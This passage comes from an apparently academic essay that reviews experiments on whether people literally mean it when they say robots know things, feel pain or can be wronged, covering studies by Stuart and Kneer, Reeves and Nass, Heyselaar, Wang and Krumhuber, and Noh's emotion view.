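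The next screen showed the story again and asked participants to rate four more precise statements on the same seven-point scale. The first was that Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater, and the second was the same sentence with "knew" in quotation marks. The other two replaced "knew" with "had information that" and "was aware that."

Stuart and Kneer compared two versions of what they call the Slippery Slope hypothesis. Both hold that people take the intentional stance towards a robot and slide from there into treating it as a moral agent. In the moderate version, this happens quickly and automatically, and people would take back words such as "knew" if they thought about it. In the strong version, people consciously attribute full mental states to the robot and "mean it". Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people who did not mean it would instead choose "knew" in quotation marks or "had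 information" if offered those options.

In an earlier draft of *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer predicted that participants would be more likely to retreat in this way for the robot than for the human or the company. The results did not support this prediction. The choice of wording had a small effect overall, accounting for 1.5% of the variation, but there was no significant evidence that this effect depended on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot (p = .390, 0.4% of the variation). Stuart and Kneer concluded that the strong version was right.

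They charted the average rating for each wording and agent without printing the numbers, but they reported how closely the answers matched. In the table, 1 would mean that people's ratings of a wording rose and fell in perfect step with their ratings of plain "knew".

| Wording | Did ratings differ reliably between human, company and robot? | Correlation with plain "knew", all 513 participants | Correlation with plain "knew", the 181 who read about the robot |
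|---|---|---|---|
| knew | No | – | – |
| "knew" (in quotation marks) | No | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| had information | No | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| was aware | No | 0.940 | 0.906 |

Some of this agreement is automatic, because about half of the participants had read that Jarvis did not know about the pollution and so had good reason to reject all four statements.

### Did anyone notice the quotation marks?

Writers put quotation marks around a word for several reasons. "He 'knew' it would rain" can mean that he sort of knew, or that he wrongly thought he knew. The marks can also show that the writer is repeating somebody else's word, or add emphasis, as they apparently do on shop signs for "fresh" fish. Stuart and Kneer intended the "sort of" meaning, but their participants may not have understood it.

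Many participants may not have noticed the quotation marks. The people who read about the robot rated plain "knew" on both screens, in almost the same sentence, and the correlation between those two ratings was 0.906. On the second screen, the correlation between ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks was 0.968. So the quotation marks seem to have affected people's answers less than moving to the next screen did.

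The answers about the human suggest the same thing. Putting "knew" in quotation marks is odd if an employee really did know about the pollution, so attentive participants should have marked that sentence down for him. If they thought the robot knew only in a manner of speaking, they should also have marked it down more for him than for the robot. The small effect of wording suggests that they did little of either.

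"Had information" is a clearer alternative, but people could accept it without rejecting "knew", because somebody who knows that a fertiliser pollutes the water also has information that it does. Participants who took "the robot knew" to mean that the robot had the information stored would therefore agree with both sentences about equally strongly, as people did in the study. The retreat that Stuart and Kneer had in mind required participants to reject "knew", but people who use the word in a technical sense have no reason to reject it. A question that forced them to choose between "it really knew" and "it only had the information" would have been more revealing.

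The statistics are also a problem. A test for any difference among four wordings has three degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons, and a test of whether those differences vary among three agents has six. Stuart and Kneer report one and two, so they most likely tested instead whether ratings rose or fell steadily from the first wording to the last. If people retreated, we would expect them to mark the robot down on plain "knew" and "was aware", which came first and last, but not on the two cautious wordings in between. A test for a steady trend could miss that pattern completely. A large drop should still have shown up when Stuart and Kneer compared the agents on each wording separately, and it did not, but a small one could have escaped both tests.

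### The story had already said so

Participants who agreed that Jarvis knew had just read "Jarvis knows this". Stuart and Kneer themselves treat the large effect of this sentence as a check that people had taken the story in. A participant who thinks no robot could know anything must either contradict the story or go along with it, and many people in an online survey would go along with it. Similarly, few readers of a children's book would mark "the rabbit knew the time" as false. The second screen showed the story again, so it didn't remove this pressure.

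The materials may also have made the robot seem like a person. It had a human name, and the statements called it "he". Stuart and Kneer describe the robot differently in their paper's main text and its appendix, where the robot is one "who can take his own decisions". In their earlier draft, they worried that participants might be imagining very futuristic, human-like machines, and suggested repeating the experiment with a computer in a box.

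Participants were about as willing to say that the company, Jarvis Ltd., knew about the pollution as to say that the employee did, and they didn't switch to the cautious wordings for the company either. Some philosophers think that a company can literally know things beyond what its staff know, but for many people, "the company knew" is surely short for "somebody in charge knew." If these people passed the test while speaking loosely about the company, others could have done the same with a robot.

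The answers about desire are less open to this worry, because the story never said whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. Participants on average denied that the robot wanted to, but they also denied it of the human, because Jarvis's aim was to get more potatoes. Their denial therefore doesn't show whether they think robots can want things.

### When somebody gets hurt

Stuart and Kneer also found a hint that people sometimes attribute less knowledge to robots than to humans. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the human's (p = .027). When nobody fell ill, the ratings were about the same (p = .910). Participants also blamed the robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = .047), although one would expect a worse outcome to attract more blame.

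Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real damage occurs, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's knowledge and guilt to keep looking for one. This explanation, if right, is hard to reconcile with Stuart and Kneer's main conclusion, because people who really mean that a robot knew about a risk shouldn't change their minds when the weather turns out dry. The technical view can explain the change better, because loose talk does no harm when nothing went wrong, but people speak more carefully when they need to find out who is guilty. The evidence is thin, though. The overall test of whether the outcome affected knowledge ratings differently for the three agents was not significant (p = .102), so the difference for the robot may be due to chance.

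### Knowledge that makes an action worse

The moral ratings are this experiment's best evidence for the literal reading. Participants judged the pollution much more wrong when Jarvis knew about it than when Jarvis did not, and the difference was about as large for the robot as for the human (p = .575 for a difference among the agents). They also blamed every agent more for acting knowingly. The effect of knowledge on blame may have varied somewhat between the agents, but the variation was not quite significant (p = .058).

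This matters because part of having a concept is knowing what follows from it. People judge that a man acted worse if he knew the water would be polluted than if he didn't. Participants judged a robot the same way, without having to notice quotation marks or being asked directly about the connection. The story said that Jarvis knew but not that this made the action wrong, so they weren't just repeating what they had read.

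Stuart and Kneer describe earlier research that supports the same conclusion. Voiklis and colleagues found that people gave the same reasons for blaming a robot as for blaming a human, such as what the agent thought and intended and whether it could choose. Lee and colleagues found that people expected a Chinese robot to recognise landmarks in Hong Kong better than those in New York, as they would expect of a Chinese person.

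The technical view could easily explain the findings about landmarks, since engineers in China are more likely to give a robot pictures of Hong Kong. Blame is harder to explain, because participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, not how badly it was built. Perhaps people call a robot's action wrong to mean that a machine which has data about a danger and goes ahead anyway is a worse machine than one without the data. But then "blame" and "wrong" would also have to change their meanings when applied to a robot, and change them in step with "know". That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that all three words keep their ordinary meanings.

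A participant could still be reasoning within the story that if this robot knew, then it did wrong. That reasoning uses the ordinary concept of knowledge, but it doesn't require the participant to believe that any actual robot knows anything. So the moral ratings are stronger evidence against the technical view than against fictionalism.

Stuart and Kneer offered alternative wordings only for knowledge, so we can't extend their result to pain or to being wronged. Their method might work better for pain, because a robot can detect damage without feeling pain, whereas a robot that knows about the pollution must have the information. Researchers could ask people to rate "the robot felt pain" alongside "the robot detected damage". People who meant only that the robot detected damage would then have a reason to reject the claim that it felt pain.

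## Do people talk this way out of social habit?

People might also say out of habit that a robot knows something, without intending a technical sense or believing it. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes a research team that demonstrated a one-legged hopping robot to computer specialists. The team said that the robot had a memory, could focus its attention and could accept punishment and reward. Nobody at the meeting noticed that these words came from human psychology.

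On the habit view, when a robot has a name and talks or makes decisions, participants in experiments automatically respond to it as they would to a person. They tick "agree" without asking themselves whether the sentence is true.

### Good manners towards a computer

The best-known evidence for such habits is about politeness. If a teacher asks you how good her lesson was, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. Reeves and Nass tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way.

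They asked 22 daily computer users to learn from a computer that displayed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. It presented 20 facts, such as that "30% of all American teenagers kiss on the first date". It then tested the participants and told them it had done a great job. Half of them evaluated the session on the same computer, and the other half used a different computer across the room. Both groups rated how well 22 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly", described the session.

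People who answered on the computer that had taught them gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their answers also varied less, as we would expect if they were being polite instead of honest. Reeves and Nass found the same difference when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when they used computers that spoke.

Afterwards, all participants confidently denied that they had changed their answers to be polite to a computer, or ever would. Reeves and Nass believed them and concluded that the politeness was automatic and unconscious.

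Reeves and Nass also considered whether participants had been pretending the computer was a person, or had been polite to its programmer. Nobody reported doing either, but Reeves and Nass can't put much weight on these reports, because they argue that people are often unaware of their own social responses. Their better argument against the programmer explanation is that participants who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so they had no reason to be more honest about the programmer's work on the second machine.

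### Mindlessness

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) explains such behaviour with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports three field experiments on whether people sometimes respond to a request without attending to what it means. In the most famous one, someone asked to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Everyone in the queue has to make copies, so that is no reason for going first, but for small requests it worked about as well as a real reason.

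According to Nass and Moon, people have learned scripts for dealing with one another, such as praising a teacher who asks for feedback. A computer that uses words and responds to what people do provides enough social cues to trigger them. People then follow the scripts and ignore the cues that they are dealing with a machine.

The same explanation covers more than politeness. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews research on this theory, which is called CASA, short for "computers are social actors". In one experiment it describes, people rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. In another, people rated a computer more favourably if the researchers had told them it was their teammate.

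These experiments give little support to the idea that habit explains why people say robots know things. Reeves and Nass deliberately chose experienced computer users, who were unlikely to believe that computers have feelings, and showed that their behaviour didn't match their beliefs. But participants in the robot experiments state that the robot knows something. Habit can explain their answers only if people also agree with statements out of habit. They may do so, but their politeness to computers doesn't show it.

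### The effect that disappeared

The politeness effect may no longer exist, at least for ordinary computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original procedure closely. Participants gave the computer an average score of 5.7 whether they answered on that computer or a different one (d = −0.03). Heyselaar reports that the averages in the original study were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one.

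The original evidence came from two experiments, one with text and one with voices, which Nass and colleagues reported in *Are people polite to computers?* (1999). Each had only 30 people, split into three groups, and small studies often exaggerate effects. Heyselaar could have missed a slight effect, but almost certainly not one as large as Nass and colleagues reported.

Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers in the 1990s because computers that behaved socially were new. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* supports this explanation, reporting that adults under 30 no longer show the effect but people aged 43 to 51 still do. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average.

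Heyselaar also considers whether people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer could see what they typed into the second, they may have been polite on both. Both of Heyselaar's groups scored close to the original polite group, which fits this idea. But the two studies were done about thirty years apart in different countries, so the comparison is weak evidence.

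The failed replication counts more against Reeves and Nass's explanation of the habit than against Nass and Moon's. Reeves and Nass thought that people respond socially to machines because human brains evolved when anything that acted like a person was a person. Brains haven't evolved noticeably since the 1990s, so if this explanation were right, the effect should still appear. Nass and Moon thought that people follow learned scripts, and people can learn new ones. Gambino and colleagues argue that people have now developed separate scripts for machines, which they follow just as mindlessly. Barking orders at a voice assistant may therefore be as much a habit as thanking it.

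Robots and chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues, so the old habits may still apply to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts this for chatbots. But the evidence is mixed. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not treat robots as considerately as they treated humans in a task designed to measure considerate behaviour. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which people's politeness declined faster during conversations with AI than with humans.

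Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage and appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. Social cues therefore don't simply override people's knowledge that they are dealing with a machine.

### Three versions of Jarvis

If people say "the robot knew" out of a fixed habit, the robot's abilities should make little difference. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested this by reusing the story of Jarvis, the robot that manages potato fields, and varying its abilities between versions. They recruited 374 Americans online and excluded those who failed an attention or comprehension check, which left 347.

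| Version of Jarvis | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Unsophisticated | Has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". Can interact only in limited ways and has no understanding of other minds. |
| Semi-sophisticated | Also has the concepts "pollution" and "human health". Can use language to interact, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people think. |
| Sophisticated | Also develops something like emotions. For example, it learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor. |

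In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. As before, many people fall ill in one ending and nobody does in the other.

Participants then rated how much they agreed, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"), that Jarvis "knew that using the fertilizer would put the health of people" in the area at risk, and that it was "wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer." They also rated how much blame Jarvis deserved for using it, from 1 ("no blame") to 7 ("a lot of blame").

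Kneer and Stuart found that Jarvis's abilities had a large effect on whether people thought it knew about the risk. After setting aside the variation due to other factors, its abilities accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings of its knowledge (partial eta squared = 0.347) and about 13% in ratings of blame (0.131). Whether anyone fell ill had no significant overall effect on either rating.

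Both effects came from the unsophisticated version of Jarvis, which people rated reliably lower than the other two for knowledge and blame. As a group, they did not accept that it knew about the risk. Ratings did not differ reliably between the semi-sophisticated version and the sophisticated one, which added quasi-emotions.

These results are evidence that people weren't following a fixed script. All three robots had the same name and job, and participants read that each was aware of the probability of pollution. If these features had been enough to make people automatically say "it knew", the three groups should have given similar answers. Instead, people mostly didn't say "it knew" about a robot that had no concept of human health, which is a sensible reason to deny that it knew people's health was at risk. They also weren't more likely to say Jarvis knew when it had something like emotions,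 even though emotions would make it seem more human.

Participants also seem to have thought about the company that owned Jarvis. When Jarvis was unsophisticated, they rated the company as more aware of the risk and its decision to use Jarvis as more wrong. This makes sense if they thought a robot that can't recognise a danger to health needs more supervision.

However, Jarvis's abilities made no significant difference to how wrong people thought its action was. This is hard to reconcile with Stuart and Kneer's earlier experiment, in which people thought the robot's action was more wrong if it knew about the pollution. Perhaps some participants took "wrong" to mean that using the fertiliser was a mistake. The link between knowledge and blame did hold, and blame is harder to interpret as a judgment that the fertiliser was a bad choice.

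### Can a habit respond to cues?

A defender of the habit view can reply that habits can depend on the situation. An experienced driver brakes by habit, but only when something is in the way. Nass and Moon themselves say that a thing must present enough social cues to trigger a social response, so the unsophisticated Jarvis may have presented too few.

Kneer and Stuart's experiment can't rule out social habit, because the semi-sophisticated Jarvis differed from the unsophisticated one both in its concepts and in its ability to use language to interact with people. Language is a cue that is supposed to trigger social scripts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe one robot that chats fluently but has no concept of human health, and another that has the concept but can't chat. If people speak out of social habit, they should say that the chatty robot knew about the risk,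 but if they are thinking about what it takes to know something, they should say that the other one did.

Quasi-emotions had no effect, which is a problem for the social-habit reply, since something like distress should also be a social cue. Defenders of the reply could say that the semi-sophisticated Jarvis already gave enough cues. But if they can decide after each experiment which cues were enough, their view will fit any result.

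The reply also makes the habit view harder to distinguish from the literal reading. Suppose people habitually say "it knew" when, and only when, something has the relevant information and the concepts needed to understand it. That habit sounds like an ordinary grasp of the word "know". Fluent speakers use most words without thinking about them, and someone who automatically says "there's a dog" still means that there is a dog. So showing that people speak automatically doesn't show that they speak non-literally. The habit would also have to lead them to say things they would take back if they noticed what they were saying. When Stuart and Kneer offered participants more cautious wordings than "knew", the participants showed little sign of taking "knew" back.

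This evidence comes from people who read a story and passed an attention check. People may still talk out of habit when a robot greets them in a shop, even if they choose their words more carefully in a questionnaire.

### Pain and being wronged

Kneer and Stuart didn't ask whether Jarvis felt anything, so they provide no direct evidence about emotion terms. But Wieringa and colleagues' experiments with George, the stabbed robot, support a similar argument, because the description of George's emotional abilities affected the pain ratings much more than the stabbing did. Most participants also denied that George could feel pain, so people don't automatically say "it can feel pain" about anything that somebody attacks. People reading about a robot therefore seem to consider, to some extent, what the robot can do when they use the word "pain". They might react differently to a robot that yelps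 in front of them.

The argument is weaker for moral-patiency terms, because describing George as emotional or the assistant Corion as sentient barely changed people's moral judgments. People may have been applying a familiar rule against hurting others on purpose. The wrongdoer breaks that rule in all of Ward and colleagues' stories, whether the victim is a robot, a patient or a corpse. But people may also have been thinking carefully about something other than the victim's feelings, such as property or cruelty, so their answers don't show that they spoke out of habit.

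The original politeness experiments are more relevant to claims about wronging robots than to words like "know". People are polite partly to avoid hurting someone's feelings, and Reeves and Nass's participants apparently avoided criticising a computer directly while denying that they were being polite to it. Similarly, having learned not to insult anyone could lead someone to say that it is wrong to insult a robot, even if they don't believe that a robot can be wronged.

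## When people say a robot suffers, are they voicing their own empathy?

The robotics company Boston Dynamics filmed its staff kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. Some viewers felt sorry for it. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) quotes their comments, including "Poor Spot!" and "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong".

A person can write "Poor Spot!" without believing that the kick hurt. Noh thinks that people who agree that a robot feels pain, or that nobody should harm it, are likewise voicing their own affective empathy, even though they phrase it as a statement about the robot.

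### Noh's argument

Noh's argument for the emotion view goes roughly as follows.

1. People feel affective empathy for some robots, such as a toy dinosaur that somebody is mistreating, but not for others, such as a robot that works in a shop.
2. They tend to say that a robot has emotions if they feel for it, and to deny it if they don't.
3. They also tend to say that a robot should not be harmed if they feel for it.
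4. Affective empathy isn't essential in this way when people talk about other people. A dentist can say that a patient is in pain without sharing any of it.
5. So when people apply emotion-terms and moral-patiency-terms to robots, they express their own empathy, and not the concepts they express when they talk about humans.

Agency-terms escape the argument because people say that a robot knows something whether or not they feel for it.

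### A dinosaur that people petted and tortured

The evidence for the first step comes from a study using Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, which can act as if it were happy, frightened or in pain. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people a video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. There were 40 participants, according to Nature World News (2013). Some had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand, and the others had never seen it.

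The researchers asked participants how they felt and measured their skin conductance, which rises when people are emotionally aroused. Participants were more aroused during the torture video than during the friendly one. After the torture video, they also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for Pleo. Participants who had already met Pleo reacted no differently from those who hadn't.

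Skin conductance can't distinguish pity from shock, so the reports of concern are better evidence of empathy. Those reports support Noh's first step but not his second, because people can be upset by a video of torture without saying that the victim is in pain, just as many would hate to watch somebody burn a library book without saying that the book is in pain.

In a follow-up study, 14 people in a brain scanner watched videos of a person, a robot and an inanimate object. According to the summary in *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues, 2021), viewers' brain activity was similar for the person and the robot when the treatment was affectionate, but differed when it was violent. With only 14 people this is tentative, but it suggests that watching someone hurt a robot is not quite like watching someone hurt a person.

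### The carer and the salesperson

For the second step, Noh relies mainly on Wang and Krumhuber's *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (2018). They recruited 151 people in London libraries and cafés and gave them short descriptions of four robots. One robot, for example, "can quickly learn various movements from demonstrators". Some participants then read that the robot could work as a salesperson, and others that it could be a "social caregiver" who keeps lonely people company. A third group read nothing about its function.

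Participants rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") on its capacity to "experience emotions", "have feelings" and "be emotional". The researchers averaged these ratings into an emotion score. A separate cognition score covered self-control, analytical thinking and rationality.

In a second experiment, 50 people rated robots. The researchers described some as having great social value and others as having great economic value, and said nothing about the value of the rest. In a third, 172 people saw pictures of robots' heads and read that each had high or low value of one type, either social or economic.

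| Experiment and description | Emotion (0–100) | Cognition (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| First: carer or other social function | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| First: salesperson or other economic function | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| First: no function given | 11.6 | 64.6 |
| Second: social value | 27.3 | 57.2 |
| Second: economic value | 17.1 | 58.0 |
| Second: no value given | 18.8 | 56.0 |
| Third: high social value | 36.9 | 60.0 |
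| Third: high economic value | 24.1 | 59.1 |

A social function reliably raised the emotion score in all three experiments (d ≈ 0.7 in the first and 0.5 in the third) but did not reliably change the cognition score. Even the highest emotion score, 36.9, was well below the middle of the scale, and Wang and Krumhuber acknowledge that social value helps "only to a limited extent".

Noh explains the results by proposing that people feel affective empathy for the social robot but not for the economic one. Wang and Krumhuber didn't measure how anyone felt about the robots, so this is a hypothesis. It also isn't obvious why readers would feel empathy for the carer, since nothing bad happens to it. If the description makes anyone sad, they are probably sad for the lonely people.

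Wang and Krumhuber explain why a social function leads people to ascribe emotions, although Noh also writes that they don't. Their explanation is that people infer a person's traits from their social role. They cite research in which people saw businesspeople as more capable of thought but less emotional than housewives and artists, and charities as warmer than companies. People may apply the same stereotypes to robots. They may also think that a robot could hardly keep anyone company unless its engineers had given it something like emotions. Neither inference requires empathy, and the second would fit the literal reading or the technical view, depending on what people mean by "emotions".

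Noh's other source is *Who Has a Mind?* (2021) by the psychologist Hong Im Shin. As Noh describes it, participants disagreed more often that a robot had emotions when it was economic than when it was social. This supports Wang and Krumhuber's result, but like that result, it is evidence for the emotion view only if the difference comes from empathy.

In *Uncanny Valley*, Shin found that the more human a robot looked, the more uncanny people found it. People who thought a robot was more capable of experience were also more inclined to give it moral care. Uncanny feelings are a problem for the idea that emotion terms always express empathy. Someone who finds a robot creepy because it seems to have feelings is ascribing feelings to it, but is hardly sharing them.

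### Which robot would you sacrifice?

In their last experiment, Wang and Krumhuber asked 110 people to imagine that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit a laboratory with four robots in it, and that they could put only three of the robots in a shielded room. For each robot, participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice it and how much pain and sadness it would feel if it received the shock, on scales that went up to 7 ("very much").

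| Robot | Pain and sadness | Willingness to sacrifice it |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

Participants thought the robot with high social value would suffer most, and they were least willing to sacrifice it. Wang and Krumhuber report an effect size (d) of at least 1.34 for the differences in perceived suffering, but their averages and standard deviations imply a d of only about 0.6 to 0.7. They conclude that social value gave the robot "rights as a moral patient".

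The results for the robot with high economic value undermine this conclusion. People thought it would suffer no more than the two low-value robots, but their willingness to sacrifice it was nearly two points lower. Whether a robot's value was high or low accounted for about 60% of the variation in willingness to sacrifice it, after setting aside variation due to other factors. Social value protected a robot by only 0.65 of a point more than economic value did. Most people would save an expensive machine before a cheap one, so neither empathy nor moral patiency is needed to explain most of the protection in this experiment.

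Higher ratings of suffering also went with less willingness to sacrifice (a correlation of −0.33), so suffering may have mattered somewhat. But asking which robot to sacrifice is a poor way to find out whether people think a robot can be wronged. If they don't think so, they aren't making a claim about moral patiency that the emotion view could reinterpret as an expression of empathy.

### Stories that gave no cause for empathy

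Noh uses the emotion view to explain why Huebner's participants were reluctant to say a robot feels pain or happiness. He suspects they had no reason to feel for the robot, because the descriptions covered its cognitive abilities and contained little that would move anyone. He says the same about Stuart and Kneer's participants, who agreed that the robot Jarvis knew about the pollution but not that it wanted to pollute.

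This explanation doesn't easily account for the humans in both experiments. Nothing sad happened to the ordinary human in Huebner's study either, yet people rated his capacity for pain much higher than the robot's. Noh can reply that empathy isn't essential when people talk about humans, but then he needs to explain why it is essential when they talk about robots, which he lists as a question for future research. On the literal reading, the explanation is simply that people already believe humans feel pain and doubt that robots do.

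Sytsma's participants gave reasons that fit this answer. They said a simple robot couldn't feel pain because it was metal or mechanical, and didn't cite a lack of feeling for it. People also denied that the human version of Jarvis wanted to pollute, so their denial that the robot did may have nothing to do with empathy.

Noh's explanation also fits badly with his reading of Wang and Krumhuber. If a short description of a robot's abilities gives Huebner's readers too little reason for empathy, it is hard to see why a sentence about a robot working as a carer gives Wang and Krumhuber's readers enough.

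### Feeling bad for something that feels nothing

If people say "the robot feels pain" to voice their own empathy, those who empathise with a robot should tend to say that it feels pain. Some experiments measured both.

Coeckelbergh describes a 2015 study by Suzuki and colleagues, who recorded people's brain activity while showing them pictures of human and robot hands, some with a knife about to cut a finger. The researchers interpreted the response to both kinds of hand as empathic, though it was stronger for the human hand. According to Inverse's *How we empathize with robots*, the participants still rarely said that the robot felt pain.

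Mattiassi and colleagues asked people separately about their own feelings and the victim's. They showed 163 Italian students seven two-second clips of someone pushing, kicking or throwing a person, a cat, a humanoid robot, the four-legged robot Spot, a machine-like robot similar to a robot vacuum cleaner, a smartphone or a Rubik's cube.

After each clip, the students rated how they felt while watching and how they imagined the victim felt. They used nine-point picture scales, including one from unhappy to happy, with 5 in the middle.

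| Victim | How happy students imagined it felt (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 |
| Person | 4.23 |
| Spot | 4.39 |
| Humanoid robot | 4.66 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.31 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 |

Mattiassi and colleagues concluded that the students felt bad when they watched any of the victims, including the robot, but thought that only the person and the cat felt bad. If that is right, the students distinguished their own feelings from the robot's, which is hard to explain if people who talk about a robot's feelings are describing their own.

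But Spot's score is much closer to the person's than to the cube's, so describing it as neutral seems generous. The scale is also strange, because it had no option for "it feels nothing". On another scale, the students placed the Rubik's cube well towards the end for feeling fully in control, though they presumably didn't think it felt that way. They had to give it some mood, and calm seems to have been the closest available answer to "nothing".

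Compassion and belief in a mind may also depend on different features of a robot. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people videos of robot abuse. How much of a mind people saw in a robot depended more on its abilities than on its shape, while their compassion may have depended more on its appearance.

A defender of the emotion view can accept all this. Noh's claim is about what people mean when they do say that a robot suffers, and people don't voice every feeling they have, so unvoiced empathy isn't a counterexample. But it does weaken the pattern he argues from, since people who feel empathy for a robot don't reliably say that it suffers.

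People who say that a robot has feelings without empathising with it would be a more direct problem for Noh's account. Noh recognises that some participants may have ascribed emotions to the economic robot without empathy, and he sets them aside as outliers who don't reflect typical usage. Wang and Krumhuber didn't measure empathy, so nobody knows how many of their participants did this. Noh still has to explain what these people mean. If they mean that the robot literally has feelings, other participants, who answered the same question in the same words, could have meant that too.

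### What causes a judgment and what it is about

Some objections to the emotion view would remain even if empathy and emotion-terms always went together. The objections below draw on familiar points from the philosophy of language, not on published replies to Noh.

Suppose a nervous passenger hears a noise during a flight and says that an engine is failing. Fear caused the judgment, but the judgment is about the engine. If the pilot explains that the noise was the landing gear, the passenger will take the claim back, even if they are still afraid.

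Empathy could lead people to believe that a robot suffers. Someone who watches a person torture the robot Pleo might feel awful, come to believe that Pleo is suffering, and then say "Pleo is in pain" and mean it literally. So even a perfect correlation between empathy and the use of emotion terms wouldn't show that the terms express empathy. The belief could also come before the empathy, since people generally feel sorrier for things they think are in pain. Or the robot's behaviour could produce both. Malinowska (2021) observes in *What Does It Mean to Empathise with a Robot?* that designers often make social robots look and act like humans. A robot that whimpers gives people a reason both to pity it and to believe it is in pain.

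Noh's wording sometimes fits this alternative better than the emotion view. He asks why an economic robot leaves people unmoved and why they "therefore" do not regard it as sentient, which makes empathy a cause of what people believe. In the journal version of his paper, *Interpreting ordinary uses of psychological and moral terms in the AI domain* (2023), he concludes that ordinary people's judgments about where emotion-terms and moral-patiency-terms apply are fallacious. Someone whose pity leads them to believe that a robot suffers may well be mistaken about the robot, but someone who is only voicing pity is not.

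To test whether people mean the claim literally or are voicing their own empathy, researchers could show them a whimpering robot, ask whether it is in pain, and then explain that it has no sensors and is playing a recording. Participants who meant the claim literally should tend to take it back, even if the video still upsets them. Those who were only voicing empathy should keep saying the robot is in pain for as long as they feel that empathy.

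### Cats and people

Empathy also affects what people say about living things. A juror who feels for an injured man will probably rate his pain as worse than an unsympathetic juror will, but both are talking about the man's pain.

Similarly, the students in Mattiassi and colleagues' study felt worst about the cat and also imagined that the cat felt worst. If a match between people's empathy and the feelings they ascribe showed that they were really talking about themselves, "the cat is suffering" would be about the students. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Noh assumes, for the sake of his argument, that moral-patiency terms mean the same for animals as for humans.

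Noh's best reply is his fourth step, that people can recognise a human's pain, and presumably a cat's, without sharing it, but ascribe pain to a robot only when they share it. The argument then depends on hardly any participants ascribing feelings to robots without empathy, and he sets those participants aside.

### Sharing a feeling that isn't there

The philosopher Brittney Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that, on standard accounts, emotional empathy requires a target that has emotions. She holds that ChatGPT has none and concludes that whatever people feel towards it is not empathy. Psychologists who study empathy with robots use the word more loosely.

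Her argument is about what empathy requires rather than what people say, but it raises a problem for the emotion view. To feel affective empathy for a robot, people must believe, or at least imagine, that it feels something. If they believe it is in pain, as the literal reading says they do, it would be odd if they didn't mean to express that belief when they say "it's in pain". If they only imagine the pain, they may be speaking as part of a pretence, and fictionalism describes their words better.

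The emotion view is most plausible when people react without thinking about what the robot feels. Currie mentions the reflex that makes people wince at the sight of someone else's pain, and people might well wince when a knife approaches a robot's finger. But wincing is very different from agreeing with a written statement about a robot described in a paragraph.

### "If it feels pain, we should stop"

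People also use words for feelings in sentences that don't say the robot feels anything. Suppose an engineer testing how well a robot withstands blows tells a colleague, "If it feels pain, we should stop." The speaker may feel no empathy for the robot and may be fairly sure that it feels no pain, so they can't be voicing empathy in the first half of the sentence. That half also doesn't mean "if I feel for it", because the engineers would decide whether to stop by examining the robot, not their own feelings.

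Suppose some engineers say of a robot, "If it feels pain, we should stop," then examine it and conclude, "It does feel pain, so we should stop." The conclusion follows only if "feels pain" means the same thing both times. It doesn't follow if the phrase describes the robot in the first remark and voices empathy in the second. The philosopher Peter Geach used the same kind of argument against the theory that people who call an act wrong are merely expressing disapproval. Talk of wronging a robot raises the same problem, since people can say "if the robot can be wronged, we need new laws" without feeling anything for a robot.

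"I feel terrible for it, but I know it can't feel anything" makes perfect sense, and many viewers of the Pleo video would probably have said it. This is also a problem for the emotion view, which implies that the second half of the sentence should take back the first.

A defender could answer that empathy affects what people mean on particular occasions without changing what the word means. People who say "I'm starving" before dinner are exaggerating, and pointing out that a starving person would need a doctor doesn't refute them. Perhaps "the robot is in agony" is a similar exaggeration. The argument about the engineers doesn't refute this version. But people usually know when they are exaggerating and will say so if someone takes them literally. The defender should therefore expect participants to back down when researchers ask whether they mean it.

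People also have less obvious reason to exaggerate in a questionnaire than in a comment like "Poor Spot!", which they might write under a video when they are upset. Wang and Krumhuber's first participants were in a library or café, rating four robots' capacity to have feelings from 0 to 100 on a sheet of paper.

### Can people talk a robot into moral standing?

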